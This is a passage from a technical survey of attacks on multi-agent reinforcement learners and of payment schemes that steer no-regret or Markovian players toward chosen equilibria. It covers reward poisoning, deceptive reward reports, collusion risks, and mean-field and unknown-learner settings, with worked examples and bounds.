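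The attacker tried either to maximize the first robot's reward or to minimize the rewards of the other two. Over 10 million episodes, the black-box attack performed almost as well as the mixed attack that started with the right target. Liu and Lai plot these results without reporting totals. The experiments used at most three players, so they provide little evidence of how the amount of manipulation required grows with the number of players.

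These learners store a separate value for each state, which is impossible in large environments. Attacks on learners that use neural networks have mostly targeted one learner at a time. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that reduces performance in Atari games to near-random levels by delaying or omitting rewards, and another that makes the learner choose the action the attacker wants in 75 per cent of the targeted states.

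Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried their test on neural-network environments, after learning a linear approximation of each. Environments classed as resistant were markedly harder to poison than those classed as vulnerable, but the test's guarantee applies only to the linear approximation. For attacks on several learners, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) still cites two works from 2023, one by Liu and Lai and the other the offline attack by Wu and colleagues.

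### Manipulation by another player

A player can also influence the others without controlling the channel between them and the environment. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, study a player who lies about its own rewards. The other player, the victim, knows its own rewards but has to rely on what it hears about the attacker's. In their example, the victim's reward comes first:

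| | Attacker plays Left | Attacker plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays Up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Victim plays Down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the victim knows the true rewards, it expects the attacker to play Left, so it plays Down and the attacker gets 0. If the attacker convinces the victim that Right is the attacker's dominant action, the victim plays Up. The attacker plays Left and gets 5, while the victim gets 0.

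The lie requires no payment and changes no actual payoff, but it gives the attacker less power than reward poisoning. The attacker can induce only best responses to a policy the victim believes the attacker will follow. McMahan and colleagues find the best lie by letting the attacker pretend that each of its actions in turn is dominant. For each action, they calculate how the victim would respond and what payoff the attacker could then guarantee itself. In a Markov game, they repeat this for every state, working backwards from the last period. The calculation takes polynomial time but considers only lies in which the attacker has a dominant policy.

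The attack works only if the victim believes that rational players never use strictly dominated actions. A victim who ignored the attacker's claims could choose between Up and Down by tossing a coin, which guarantees it an average reward of 0.5. The attacker would still get 2.5 on average by playing Left, because it knows the victim's rewards and can predict this response. The lie would probably be harder to sustain in repeated play, where the victim could see the attacker choosing Left.

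*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who controls one player while the other learns. The attacker changes its player's behaviour so that the victim's best response is the target policy. The design cost measures how far this behaviour departs from that player's usual policy.

In their example, the controlled player chooses a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching that choice, 0 for a mismatch, and a fixed reward r between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The controlled player normally always chooses a, so the victim does too. The attacker wants doing nothing to be better for the victim than either other action by at least ε. Its best attack is to make the controlled player choose a or b with equal probability, but the victim can still earn 0.5 on average by choosing either one. The attack is therefore possible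 only if r is at least 0.5 + ε.

For instance, if r is 0.7 and ε is 0.1, the controlled player can choose a 60 per cent of the time. Matching then earns at most 0.6 on average, while doing nothing earns 0.7. If r is 0.5, no behaviour by the controlled player will work. An attacker who could change rewards without limit would raise r to 1 + ε.

With several states, even deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard. The controlled player's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and the states it visits, and these effects interact. The problem becomes tractable if the controlled player does not influence the transitions and the victim's target policy keeps visiting every state.

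For the general case, Mohammadi and colleagues propose a search that changes the controlled player's policy in small steps and recalculates how often each state is visited after each step. In an inventory game and a nine-state navigation game, the search found attacks that required smaller policy changes than simple fixed strategies did. Attacks required larger changes, and were sometimes impossible, when the victim learned less accurately or the attacker only partly controlled the other player.

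Mohammadi and colleagues also trained neural networks for both players with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The victim earned more reward the closer it got to a goal, but the attacker wanted it to stop at a distance from it. For each setting, they trained five attacking policies and then five new victims against each. When the training put enough weight on reaching the attacker's target, the learned attacks brought victims closer to that target than random or hand-written behaviour did. The learned attacks also had a lower attack cost, except that one hand-written policy had a similar cost when the players moved along a line.

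## Paying no-regret players to reach a chosen equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues study what they call steering, in which a designer can add payments during play but cannot fine anyone, override actions or misreport rewards. As in the work of Ma and colleagues, the designer assumes only that the players have low regret. The designer knows the game and an upper bound R(T) on each player's regret over T rounds.

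The designer wants both the average payment per round and the distance from the target to approach zero as T grows. The distance is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often the outcome occurred and how often it would occur at the target. If the target is a single profile, the distance is twice the share of rounds in which the players don't play that profile.

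Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the largest payment in any round is P. R(T) bounds regret measured in units of P + 1, the full range of rewards plus payments.

### Why a fixed total budget is not enough

A designer can implement a Nash equilibrium without paying anything if the players avoid dominated actions. But no-regret players may sometimes play dominated actions, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer therefore cannot steer them to the equilibrium with a total budget that stays fixed as play continues.

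In their example, two players earn 0.5 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The designer wants both to choose B and can spend at most M in total. Suppose the players behave as follows:

1. For the first M² rounds, they play any Nash equilibrium of the game that the current payments create.
2. After that, they both choose A whenever this is an equilibrium.
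3. If it is not, the designer must be offering somebody more than 0.5 to switch to B while the other stays with A. The players choose that outcome and collect the money.

Each round of the third kind costs the designer more than 0.5, so a budget of M allows at most 2M of them. Only these rounds can add to the players' regret, by at most one unit each, so the total is at most 2M. This is less than 2√T once T exceeds M², so the players keep an ordinary regret guarantee. With a budget of 100, they choose A in all but 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts.

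The designer's total budget must therefore grow with T, but it can grow more slowly than T. These players are a worst case. Zhang and colleagues leave open which learning algorithms a designer could steer with a finite budget.

### The payment rule for one-shot games

For a game with a single payoff table, the designer promises each player who plays the target action:

- α, if everybody else does too
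- 1 + α, if anybody else does not.

A player who deviates receives no payment. If the others comply, the target action is at least as good as any other before payments, because the target is an equilibrium. If someone else deviates, the extra payment of 1 covers the most a player could lose by choosing the target action. In both cases the bonus makes the target action better by at least α, so it is strictly dominant.

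The altered prisoners' table, in which a lone confessor serves 3 years, is a stag hunt. To put its sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, let 5 years be a reward of 0 and 2 years a reward of 1, so that each year is worth a third. With α = 0.1, the rewards including payments are:

| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 0.67 |
| First confesses | 0.67, 1.1 | 0.33, 0.33 |

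Joint confession was an equilibrium of the original table, but silence is now better whatever the other prisoner does.

A large bonus makes players learn faster, but the designer has to pay it in every successful round. To find the best size, let $\delta_i$ be the share of rounds in which player i deviates. Each deviation adds at least α to that player's regret. If α is at most 1, rewards and payments together span at most 3 units, so 4R(T) is a safe bound on regret before scaling. This gives

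$$\alpha\,\delta_i\,T\;\le\;4R(T),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T}$$

The players miss the target in at most this share of rounds, so the distance from the target is at most 2ε/α. Each player receives α when it complies, plus 1 when somebody else deviates, for an average of at most α + ε/α. Setting α = √ε limits both quantities to

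$$2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

If regret grows as √T, this bound shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and total payments grow at most as $T^{3/4}$. The bound grows as √n with the number of players, so a group ten times as large needs a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Ma and colleagues' boundary design has the same rate in $T$ because its designer also keeps paying a shrinking incentive in successful rounds.

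### What the bonus costs in the stag hunt

The bonus α breaks ties, but joint silence in the stag hunt has none, because a prisoner who confesses alone already loses a third of a unit, or one year. The designer could therefore set α to zero and pay 1 only to a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses. Silence would still be better than confessing by at least a third of a unit, and the designer would pay nothing when both prisoners stayed silent.

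The next table compares the two versions for prisoners who use exponential weights and see what each action would have earned. Its figures are upper limits calculated from the earlier regret bound, with payments converted into years of prison per prisoner per round.

| Rounds | Off target, α = √ε | Payment, α = √ε | Off target, no bonus | Payment, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.5% | 0.69 years | 2.0% | 0.03 years |
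| 100 million | 3.6% | 0.22 years | 0.2% | 0.003 years |
| 10 billion | 1.2% | 0.07 years | 0.02% | 0.0003 years |

Without the bonus, total payments grow at most as $\sqrt{T}$. The general bound is $T^{3/4}$ because it also has to cover equilibria in which a player could deviate without loss.

### Sequential games with hidden information

Most of Zhang and colleagues' work concerns extensive-form games, such as poker, in which players and chance move in turn and a player may not see everything that has happened. A strategy specifies an action for every situation the player can distinguish. Let |Z| be the number of ways the game can end.

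Suppose first that the designer sees each player's whole strategy, including what the player would have done in situations that never came up. Let $x_i$ be player i's strategy, $d_i$ its target strategy and $u_i$ its expected reward before payments. The designer pays

$$\alpha\,d_i^{\top}x_i\;+\;\big[u_i(x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(x_i,x_{-i})\big]\;-\;\min_{x_i'}\big[u_i(x_i',d_{-i})-u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\big]$$

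The first term is a bonus for following the target. The second makes up the difference between what player i earned and what it would have earned if the other players had followed the target. The third does not depend on player i's choice and only keeps the payment nonnegative. Each player therefore has the same incentives as if the others were following the target, and since the target is an equilibrium, following it is best.

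In the stag hunt, a silent prisoner whose partner confesses gets 0 instead of 1, a shortfall of 1. A prisoner who confesses when the partner also confesses gets a third instead of two thirds, a shortfall of a third. The formula subtracts the smaller shortfall from both, so the silent prisoner is paid two thirds of a unit and the confessor nothing. Two thirds of a unit is worth 2 years, the same compensation that made silence dominant under Monderer and Tennenholtz's promised payments. The one-shot rule above pays more, with an extra payment of 1 unit, or 3 years.

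Payments under this rule never exceed 3, and both the average payment and the distance from the target are at most 3|Z|√ε. Both bounds again shrink at the rate $T^{-1/4}$.

### When the designer sees only the path of play

A designer watching a poker game sees the bets but not what a player who folded would have done later. The designer can therefore base payments only on how the game ended, which rules out the formula above. Zhang and colleagues show that, under this restriction, any fixed limit on the payment per round is too small to steer players to the chosen equilibrium in some games.

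One example is a stag hunt with n players, each of whom chooses Stag or Hare once. The game starts in one of n + 1 equally likely cases, and the players cannot tell which. In n of the cases, one for each player, that player acts alone and earns 0.5 for Hare or nothing for Stag. In the last case, all the players take turns, starting from a random player. If anyone chooses Hare, the game ends immediately and everyone earns nothing, but if all choose Stag, each earns 1. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose Stag, but everyone choosing Hare is also an equilibrium.

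With ten players, suppose all of them currently choose Hare. Switching to Stag costs a player 0.5 in one round out of 11, or 1/22 on average. The designer can reward the switch in two places:

- **When the player acts alone.** The designer would have to keep paying here even after everybody had switched to Stag, so its average payment would not vanish.
- **When the player starts the group game and the next player chooses Hare.** This never happens at the target, so the offer eventually costs nothing. But it happens in only one round out of 110 while the others choose Hare, so the payment would have to exceed 110/22 = 5.

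In general, the second payment must exceed n/2. The formal proof covers limits up to n/4. In the proof, all players choose Hare whenever that is an equilibrium of the game with payments, and otherwise play any other equilibrium. These players never have positive regret, but the designer either fails to reach the target or keeps paying.

The solution is to let the largest payment grow with T. If nobody has visibly left the target path, the designer pays everybody α. If somebody has, it pays P to each player who has not. With ε now standing for R(T)/T, Zhang and colleagues set

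$$\alpha=4|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4},\qquad P=2|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{-1/4}$$

and prove that the average payment is at most $8|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the distance from the target at most $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. If regret grows as √T, the average payment shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$ and the distance as $T^{-1/4}$, while P grows as $T^{1/8}$.

This rule does not always make the target dominant, because whether each player should comply can depend on whether the others do. The proof therefore starts with what happens after a deviation. A player still on the path then collects P, and if P is large, players with low regret rarely give it up by deviating too. Anyone who deviates therefore mostly faces players who are following the target. Deviating against them gains nothing, because the target is an equilibrium, and it also forfeits α.

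The constants make this guarantee very weak in practice. For a game with ten possible endings and R(T) = √T, the theorem applies only after about 655 million rounds, when α falls to 1. The bound on average payments takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ rounds to fall to 0.1.

### Advice and mixed targets

Payments alone cannot steer players to every mixed equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two players each gain 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they don't. The designer wants the equilibrium with the lowest total reward, in which each player chooses by tossing a fair coin.

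Suppose the players choose a pure equilibrium of the game with payments whenever one exists. If they match, their total reward is 2, which the designer doesn't want. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the designer must pay each player at least 2. The players randomize only if there is no pure equilibrium, which requires the designer to attach a payment of more than 2 to each mismatch. So in every round, the players either match or can expect a substantial payment, and the designer cannot reach its target with vanishing payments.

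The designer can avoid this problem by doing the randomizing itself and privately recommending an action to each player. Following the recommendation is then a pure strategy in a larger game that includes the recommendations. If it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow them in that game, the same payment rules work. Players don't have to learn exact probabilities, which was the difficulty with mixed equilibria in repeated play.

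Advice also allows correlated targets. The two agents choosing between service providers earn 6 alone on the fast one, 4 alone on the slow one, and half as much if they share. The designer had to favour one agent when it used promised payments, but with advice it can toss a coin in each round to decide who gets the fast provider, so that both earn 5 on average. If the other agent obeys, an agent advised to use the slow provider earns 4 by obeying rather than 3 by disobeying, and one advised to use the fast provider earns 6 rather than 2.

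In general, the designer can steer players to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, meaning any way of giving advice under which obeying is a Nash equilibrium. This includes all Nash equilibria and the usual correlated equilibria. The result assumes that the designer sees everything in the game, including information hidden from the players. Adding advice makes the game larger, so the designer stops giving it once two players have disobeyed, which limits the number of possible endings to the cube of the original number.

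### Finding the best equilibrium while steering

A designer may have an objective, such as total reward, without knowing which equilibrium serves it best. The designer can first compute the best equilibrium, in time polynomial in the size of the game, and then steer the players towards it. Zhang and colleagues also give a method in which the designer learns during play and each step takes much less computation.

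Let μ be the designer's way of giving advice, d the strategy of always obeying, and $u_0$ the designer's objective. The method relies on the problem

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{x}\;\;u_0(\mu,d)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[u_i(\mu,x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(\mu,d)\big]$$

The sum measures how much the players could gain by disobeying, and λ is the penalty the designer puts on those gains. If λ is above a threshold that depends on the game, the solutions are exactly the best equilibria. The designer does not know this threshold, so it chooses a larger λ for longer games.

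In each round, the designer picks μ with a no-regret algorithm and pays the players by the same rule as when it sees whole strategies. It then updates μ, using what the players actually did in place of x. The designer and the players are in effect playing a zero-sum game, so low regret on both sides brings their average play close to the game's equilibrium. The average payment, the distance from obedience and the shortfall in the designer's objective all shrink as $T^{-1/6}$.

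The designer does not need to know which deviations the players can consider. If the players can consider only some deviations, the same method reaches the best outcome that is stable against those.

A similar algorithm works in one-shot games when the designer sees only the actions. Zhang and colleagues left open the case of sequential games in which the designer sees only the path of play. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) solves this case for extensive-form correlated equilibria, in which each player receives advice only on reaching a decision. The solution works even if the designer does not know the players' rewards. The average payments shrink as $T^{-1/8}$, and the other two quantities as $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

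This result needs a stronger assumption about the players. The designer labels each round, and every player must run a separate learning process for each label, with low regret in each. A learner that pools its experience from all rounds may not satisfy this assumption.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the path-only rule on players using CFR+, a regret-minimizing algorithm for games such as poker. They first computed the best equilibrium and made no payments for the first ten rounds. They considered the theoretical settings too extreme to use, so they fixed P at 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the range of rewards and adjusted α based on how far the players were from the target.

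The games were a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a small version of Battleship, a game between a smuggler and a sheriff who accepts bribes, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. In each game, the designer tried to reach the best equilibrium of each of seven kinds. The best equilibrium was the one with the highest total reward, except in poker, where it was the one with the highest reward for the first player.

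The players reached the best value in every game and for every kind of equilibrium. In most cases they reached the exact equilibrium after a finite number of rounds, far sooner than the theory guarantees. With extensive-form correlated equilibria and the lowest P, the plots cover fewer than 20 rounds for the drivers' game, about 50 for the sheriff game and about 70 for Battleship. Some poker targets took much longer, and their plots run to several thousand rounds.

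The payments could be large before they vanished. In the sheriff game, they peaked at around 50 with the lowest P and around 300 or more with the highest, while the players' total reward at the target was only about 13. Zhang and colleagues report that a higher P speeds up convergence, although their plots for one kind of poker target cover about 2,000 rounds at the highest P and about 500 at the lowest.

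All these players used the same algorithm and were much better behaved than the worst-case players in the proofs. Zhang and colleagues also tested payments on their exponential-weights players in the stag hunt, where three of the four starting points had led to the worse equilibrium. With payments whose average per round shrank toward zero, the players reached the better equilibrium from all three.

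### Targets that are not equilibria

Vanishing payments cannot hold players at a profile that is not already an equilibrium. To see why, compare a player's regret with and without the payments. Since payments are never negative, the best fixed action earns at least as much with them as without. The player's actual total without them is lower by exactly the amount it was paid. Its regret in the original game is therefore at most its regret in the game with payments plus everything it received:

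$$\text{Regret}^{\circ}_i(T)\;\le\;\text{Regret}_i(T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_i^t(a^t)$$

If both terms on the right grow more slowly than T, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game. A single profile is a coarse correlated equilibrium only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

In the original prisoner's dilemma, a designer who wants the players to stay silent permanently must therefore pay about 2 in every round, which is Monderer and Tennenholtz's price.

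*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-player games in which the designer also controls what the players know. It shows that some profiles remain out of reach even when the designer combines this control with total payments that grow more slowly than T, and it derives a lower bound on the constant payment per round that such profiles require.

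### Players who do not keep their regret low

The designer sets α from the regret bound it assumes, so it can choose too small a bonus if the players learn more slowly than expected. The result is worse if a player does not learn at all. If one prisoner always confesses, play never reaches the target and the designer keeps paying, as in Ma and colleagues' redesigned games. Here it pays 1 + α in almost every round.

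Players might also cooperate to extract payments. Suppose the designer uses the path-only rule in the stag hunt with P = 3 and α = 0.1, and the prisoners take turns confessing. In each round, the silent prisoner gets 0 plus a payment of 3, and the one who confesses gets 0.67. Each averages 1.83 per round, compared with 1.1 if both always stay silent.

The no-regret assumption rules out taking turns, because each prisoner's regret would grow by about 0.22 per round. Regret is calculated with the partner's choices held fixed, so it doesn't account for the partner no longer taking turns if the prisoner deviated. Prisoners who understood the arrangement would have good reason to accept that regret. Under the one-shot rule, which pays only 1.1 to a prisoner who is silent alone, taking turns would earn them just 0.88 each. A higher P makes steering possible in more games but also makes collusion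 more profitable.

A single player can also gain by abandoning no-regret learning. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) build on a 2019 result about two-player games without an outside designer. It shows that under mild conditions, a player who does this against a no-regret learner can earn close to its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other respond. They prove that this is impossible if the player knows only that the learner has no regret, and not the learner's payoffs. Players who know each other's payoffs may therefore prefer to manipulate one another, in which case the designer's guarantee would not cover them.

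## Paying players whose rewards or learning rules are unknown

Zhang and colleagues' designer chooses a target using the players' rewards and sets the payments using a bound on the players' regret. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* shows that a designer who doesn't know the rewards can infer them from how no-regret players respond to payments. This designer starts out knowing only the players' available actions and that their rewards lie between 0 and 1.

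### Inferring rewards from responses to payments

The designer can learn only the differences between a player's rewards for different actions, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the player's behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a prisoner would behave the same way if every possible prison sentence were a year longer.

A designer who raises the payment for silence until the prisoner stops confessing can misjudge the prisoner's rewards, because a no-regret learner's choices also depend on rewards from earlier rounds. Suppose 5 years in prison is a reward of 0 and 1 year is a reward of 1, so that confessing is better by 0.25. For a prisoner who uses exponential weights, confession's total advantage after 1,000 rounds without payments is 250. If the designer then pays 0.3 for silence, silence is better by 0.05 per round, but it takes 5,000 rounds to offset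 the 250. A designer who gave up sooner would wrongly conclude that confession is worth at least 0.3 more to the prisoner than silence.

The solution is for the designer to play a zero-sum game against the learner. Take a single player with A actions. The designer offers between 0 and 2 for each action, and the offers always add up to A. After each round, it lowers the offer for the action the player chose and raises the others. Let r(a) be the player's reward for action a, minus its average reward over all actions. The average offer for a then approaches

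$$1-r(a)$$

which makes every action worth exactly 1. The designer's adjustments keep the player's average total close to 1 or below. If some action had been worth more than that on average, the player would have built up regret by not choosing it more often. For the prisoner, the offers average 0.875 for confession and 1.125 for silence, and the difference is the 0.25 that the designer wanted to know.

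With several players, the designer must repeat this for each player and each combination of the others' actions. The designer privately tells the others what to do and pays them 2 for obeying, which outweighs any difference in their rewards. The method requires each player to have low regret separately for each kind of message, so that what happened under one message cannot distort behaviour under another.

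This takes a long time in large groups. Each round reveals at most one joint action, while the number of unknown differences grows with the number of profiles, Aⁿ. With two actions per player and a precision of 0.01, the paper's counting argument gives a minimum of about 2,900 rounds for ten players and 3 million for twenty. The method's guarantee is much weaker, with a term that grows as the cube of the number of profiles.

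Learning about the players can also be expensive for the designer. Suppose one player prefers an action that gives every other player a reward of 0 whatever they do. In every round in which the designer wants to learn about the others, it must pay that player to choose a different action.

After estimating the rewards, the designer steers the players to the outcome that benefits it most after payments. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' designer, it may keep paying. In the original prisoner's dilemma, it would pay for joint silence permanently if silence were worth more to it than the 2 years' compensation per round. Its average result falls short of the best achievable by an amount that shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. The paper leaves open whether a designer can learn several players' rewards without sending messages, and whether it can steer them without learning the whole game.

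### Large populations

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) avoids counting joint actions by assuming the players are interchangeable. If 100 commuters each choose between two roads, there are 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions. But if each commuter's journey depends only on how crowded the roads are, the designer needs just one number, the share of commuters on the first road.

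A game of this kind is a mean-field game. Each player has its own state and chooses an action in each of H periods. The population density $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the share of all players in state s who take action a in period h. A player's reward depends on its state, its action and this density, while its next state depends only on its own state and action. The density has H|S|A entries regardless of the number of players, where |S| is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

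The designer has a utility function U that measures how much it values each density, but it doesn't know the players' rewards or how their actions affect their states. In each round, the players play all H periods. The designer then sees the density and one randomly chosen player's path, including that player's rewards with some noise.

Widmer and colleagues assume that players have low regret over every stretch of rounds, bounded by $\mathcal R(T)$. Low regret over the whole game would not be enough, because a player who had done unusually well early on could ignore later payments for a long time and still have low regret overall.

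### Paying for whatever is in short supply

Suppose first that the designer knows how actions affect states, and that the players care only about payments. To reach a target density μ*, the designer pays

$$\mu^*_h(s,a)-\mu_h(s,a)+\max_{h',s',a'}\big|\mu^*_{h'}(s',a')-\mu_{h'}(s',a')\big|$$

for each action. The last term is the same for every action and only keeps payments from being negative. If 70 per cent of commuters take the first road and the designer wants 50, it pays nothing for the first road and 0.4 for the second. At 60 per cent, the payment for the second road falls to 0.2, and at the target it disappears.

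With these payments, each round adds the squared distance between μ and μ* to the population's average regret. In the commuters' case, moving from a 70–30 split to an even one would put another 20 per cent of them on the road that pays 0.4, a gain of 0.08, which equals 0.2² + 0.2². The squared distances therefore add up to at most $\mathcal R(T)$. If L limits how fast U can change with the density, the total shortfall in U over T rounds, which is the behaviour gap, is at most

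$$L\sqrt{H|\mathcal S|A\,T\,\mathcal R(T)}$$

Total payments per player are at most $2H\sqrt{T\,\mathcal R(T)}$. If regret grows as √T, both bounds grow as $T^{3/4}$.

A designer who doesn't know how actions affect states cannot tell which densities the players are able to reach. Widmer and colleagues therefore make the target a policy π†, which says how often players should take each action in each state. The shortage of an action is

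$$e_h(s,a)=\pi^{\dagger}_h(a\mid s)\,\mu_h(s)-\mu_h(s,a)$$

where $\mu_h(s)$ is the share of players in state s. The designer pays for each action according to its shortage, minus the average shortage in that state weighted by π†, plus a constant that again prevents negative payments. It can calculate all of this from the density it observes. Each round now adds the sum of the squared shortages to the population's regret, so the players approach the target policy wherever it leads them.

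### Paying players to explore

The designer still has to find out which policy is best. It keeps a set of all the transition probabilities that fit the data so far, chooses the policy that would give the highest utility under the most favourable of them, and pays the players to follow it. The designer gets the utility it wanted if this favourable assumption is right, and otherwise the players' paths provide data that help to correct the assumption.

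Each change of target lets the players build up regret again, so the designer changes it rarely. It waits until the number of observations of some action, in some state and period, has doubled. This limits the number of targets, K, to about H|S|A log₂T. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the behaviour gap is at most

$$L\sqrt{H^3|\mathcal S|A\,TK\,\mathcal R(T)}\;+\;36\,LH^3|\mathcal S|\sqrt{AT\ln\left(TH|\mathcal S|A/\delta\right)}$$

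and total payments per player are at most

$$4H\sqrt{TK\,\mathcal R(T)}$$

The second term of the gap comes from errors in the estimated transitions. Apart from logarithmic factors, both totals still grow as $T^{3/4}$ if regret grows as √T, so not knowing the transitions doesn't change the rate. But the constants are large. With five periods, ten states, two actions and a regret of exactly √T, the bound on the average payment falls to 0.1 only after about 5 × 10¹⁶ rounds.

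### When the players have rewards of their own

If the players also have rewards of their own, the designer has to offset them. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest possible reward and $r$ the player's actual reward for an action. Paying $r_{\max}-r$ would make all actions equally attractive, and the designer could then add payments for steering and exploration. Since the designer doesn't know $r$, it uses a cautious estimate that is probably too low, so it pays slightly too much.

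Widmer and colleagues measure excess payment against a designer who knows r and pays exactly $r_{\max}-r$. The excess is at most

$$4H\sqrt{T\big(K\,\mathcal R(T)+D\big)}+D$$

where D covers the errors in estimating rewards. The same D joins $K\,\mathcal R(T)$ in the bound on the behaviour gap. For several common families of reward functions, D grows roughly as √T, so the average excess payment approaches zero.

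The benchmark payment does not approach zero. Suppose commuters earn 0.8 on the motorway and 0.6 on a side road, the highest possible reward is 1, and the designer wants everyone on the motorway. The commuters already prefer the motorway, so a designer who knew this would pay nothing. The method of Widmer and colleagues keeps paying about 0.2 per commuter per round, because it raises the reward for every action to the maximum. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of offsetting the rewards may be cheaper.

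### What the mean-field assumption gives up

None of these bounds depends on the number of players, but the payments are averages per player, so a population ten times as large requires ten times the total payment.

In return, the designer gives up control over individuals. It can aim for half the commuters on each road, but it can't choose which commuters take which road. The model also leaves out games in which one player's actions change another's state, such as the two-day prisoner's dilemma, where a single confession on the first day puts both prisoners in the harsh state on the second.

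The regret formula also leaves out the effect of a player's own choice on the density. One commuter's choice changes a road's share by one percentage point if there are 100 commuters, but by 50 points if there are two. The formula therefore suits crowds and markets better than the small groups in most of the other designs. Widmer and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the density affects how players move between states.

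### Players with an unknown learning rule

Low regret is a demanding assumption for people, who tend to give too much weight to recent experience. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, consider players whose next policy depends only on their current one and on the rewards they now face:

$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid \pi_t,\;r+u_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ contains all the players' policies at step t, r is their original rewards, $u_t$ is the designer's payments and f is the learning rule, which may be partly random. Players who learn this way are called Markovian agents. The designer knows the game but not f. It has a list 𝓕 of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and can simulate each one. It gets only one attempt with the real players because it can't make them forget what they have learned.

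Steering is then a reinforcement learning problem for the designer. The state is the players' current policies, the designer's action is the payments it offers, and f determines the next state. Each step costs the designer what it pays, and after T steps it receives a reward G for the policies that the players have reached. If the players follow rule f, a steering strategy ψ is worth

$$V_f(\psi)=\beta\times(\text{expected }G\text{ after step }T)-(\text{expected total payments})$$

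to the designer, who looks for the strategy with the highest average value over all the candidate rules. The weight β sets how much the designer cares about the final result compared with the payments. Unlike in the work on no-regret players, only the final policies count towards the goal, and the payments need not shrink over time.

If the designer knew the players' learning rule f, it could choose the best payments from the current policies and the number of steps left. Without f, it also has to remember how the players responded to earlier payments. Two groups may have the same policies now, but one may have changed its policies quickly after small payments and the other slowly after large ones. The best strategy therefore depends on the whole history, and it may include payments made mainly to learn f.

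Huang and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better than the solution under one candidate rule without doing worse under another. If some strategy can get close to the goal under every rule, the solution also does so when β is large enough. The required β may be very large. With two players, two candidate rules, 500 steps and payments of up to 10, β must be 2 million to guarantee an extra error of at most 0.01. Their experiments used values of β between 10 and 100.

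### When a successful strategy exists

For a known rule, Huang and colleagues prove that success is possible with natural policy gradient, which works like exponential weights. They use this version of the stag hunt:

| | Second hunts | Second gathers |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| First gathers | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting is better only if the other player hunts more than two thirds of the time. If x is a player's probability of hunting and α is the learning rate, each step changes its log-odds by

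$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}-\ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}=\alpha\times(\text{advantage of hunting, including payments})$$

Raising the probability of hunting from 10 to 99 per cent requires a total change of 6.8. With α = 0.01 and 500 steps, hunting must be better by 1.36 on average. When both players hunt 10 per cent of the time, hunting is worse by 1.7, so the designer would at first have to pay about 3.1 for it. Once both players hunt more than two thirds of the time, hunting is better without payments.

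The general proof works the same way. The designer can bring the players as close as it likes to any target if every action starts with a positive probability and the designer has enough time and can make large enough payments. The target need not be an equilibrium, since the players only have to be there at the end. The players' estimates of their rewards can be noisy or biased, as long as they point in broadly the right direction.

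A designer who doesn't know the players' learning rule can still succeed by identifying it early enough and then steering the players. This is possible if, whatever the players' current policies, some payment would make them respond noticeably differently under each candidate rule. The number of steps needed to identify the rule then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

### Experiments with slow, fast and greedy learners

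In one test on the stag hunt, the players' learning rate varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the designer did not know which. Huang and colleagues trained one strategy for each average, and a third that kept track of how likely each was. An attempt succeeded if the players' total reward ended within 0.01 of the maximum. The table gives averages over 25 starting points:

| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: total payment | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: total payment |
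|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Tracks both possibilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who wrongly expects fast learners pays too little and usually fails, while one who wrongly expects slow learners overpays by almost half. The third strategy avoids most of the overpayment but still fails about one time in eight when the learners are slow.

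Tracking every candidate rule becomes impractical when there are many. For such cases, Huang and colleagues have the designer first choose payments that help it identify the rule, then steer the players as if its best guess were correct.

They tested this on ten players who each choose A or B and care only about payments. The designer benefits only if all ten choose A, and each player initially chooses A a third of the time. Some players are greedy and learn more slowly if the designer pays them more than a threshold amount, which prolongs the payments. Each player is one of three types (ordinary, greedy with a threshold of 0.25, or greedy with a threshold of 0.75), so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups.

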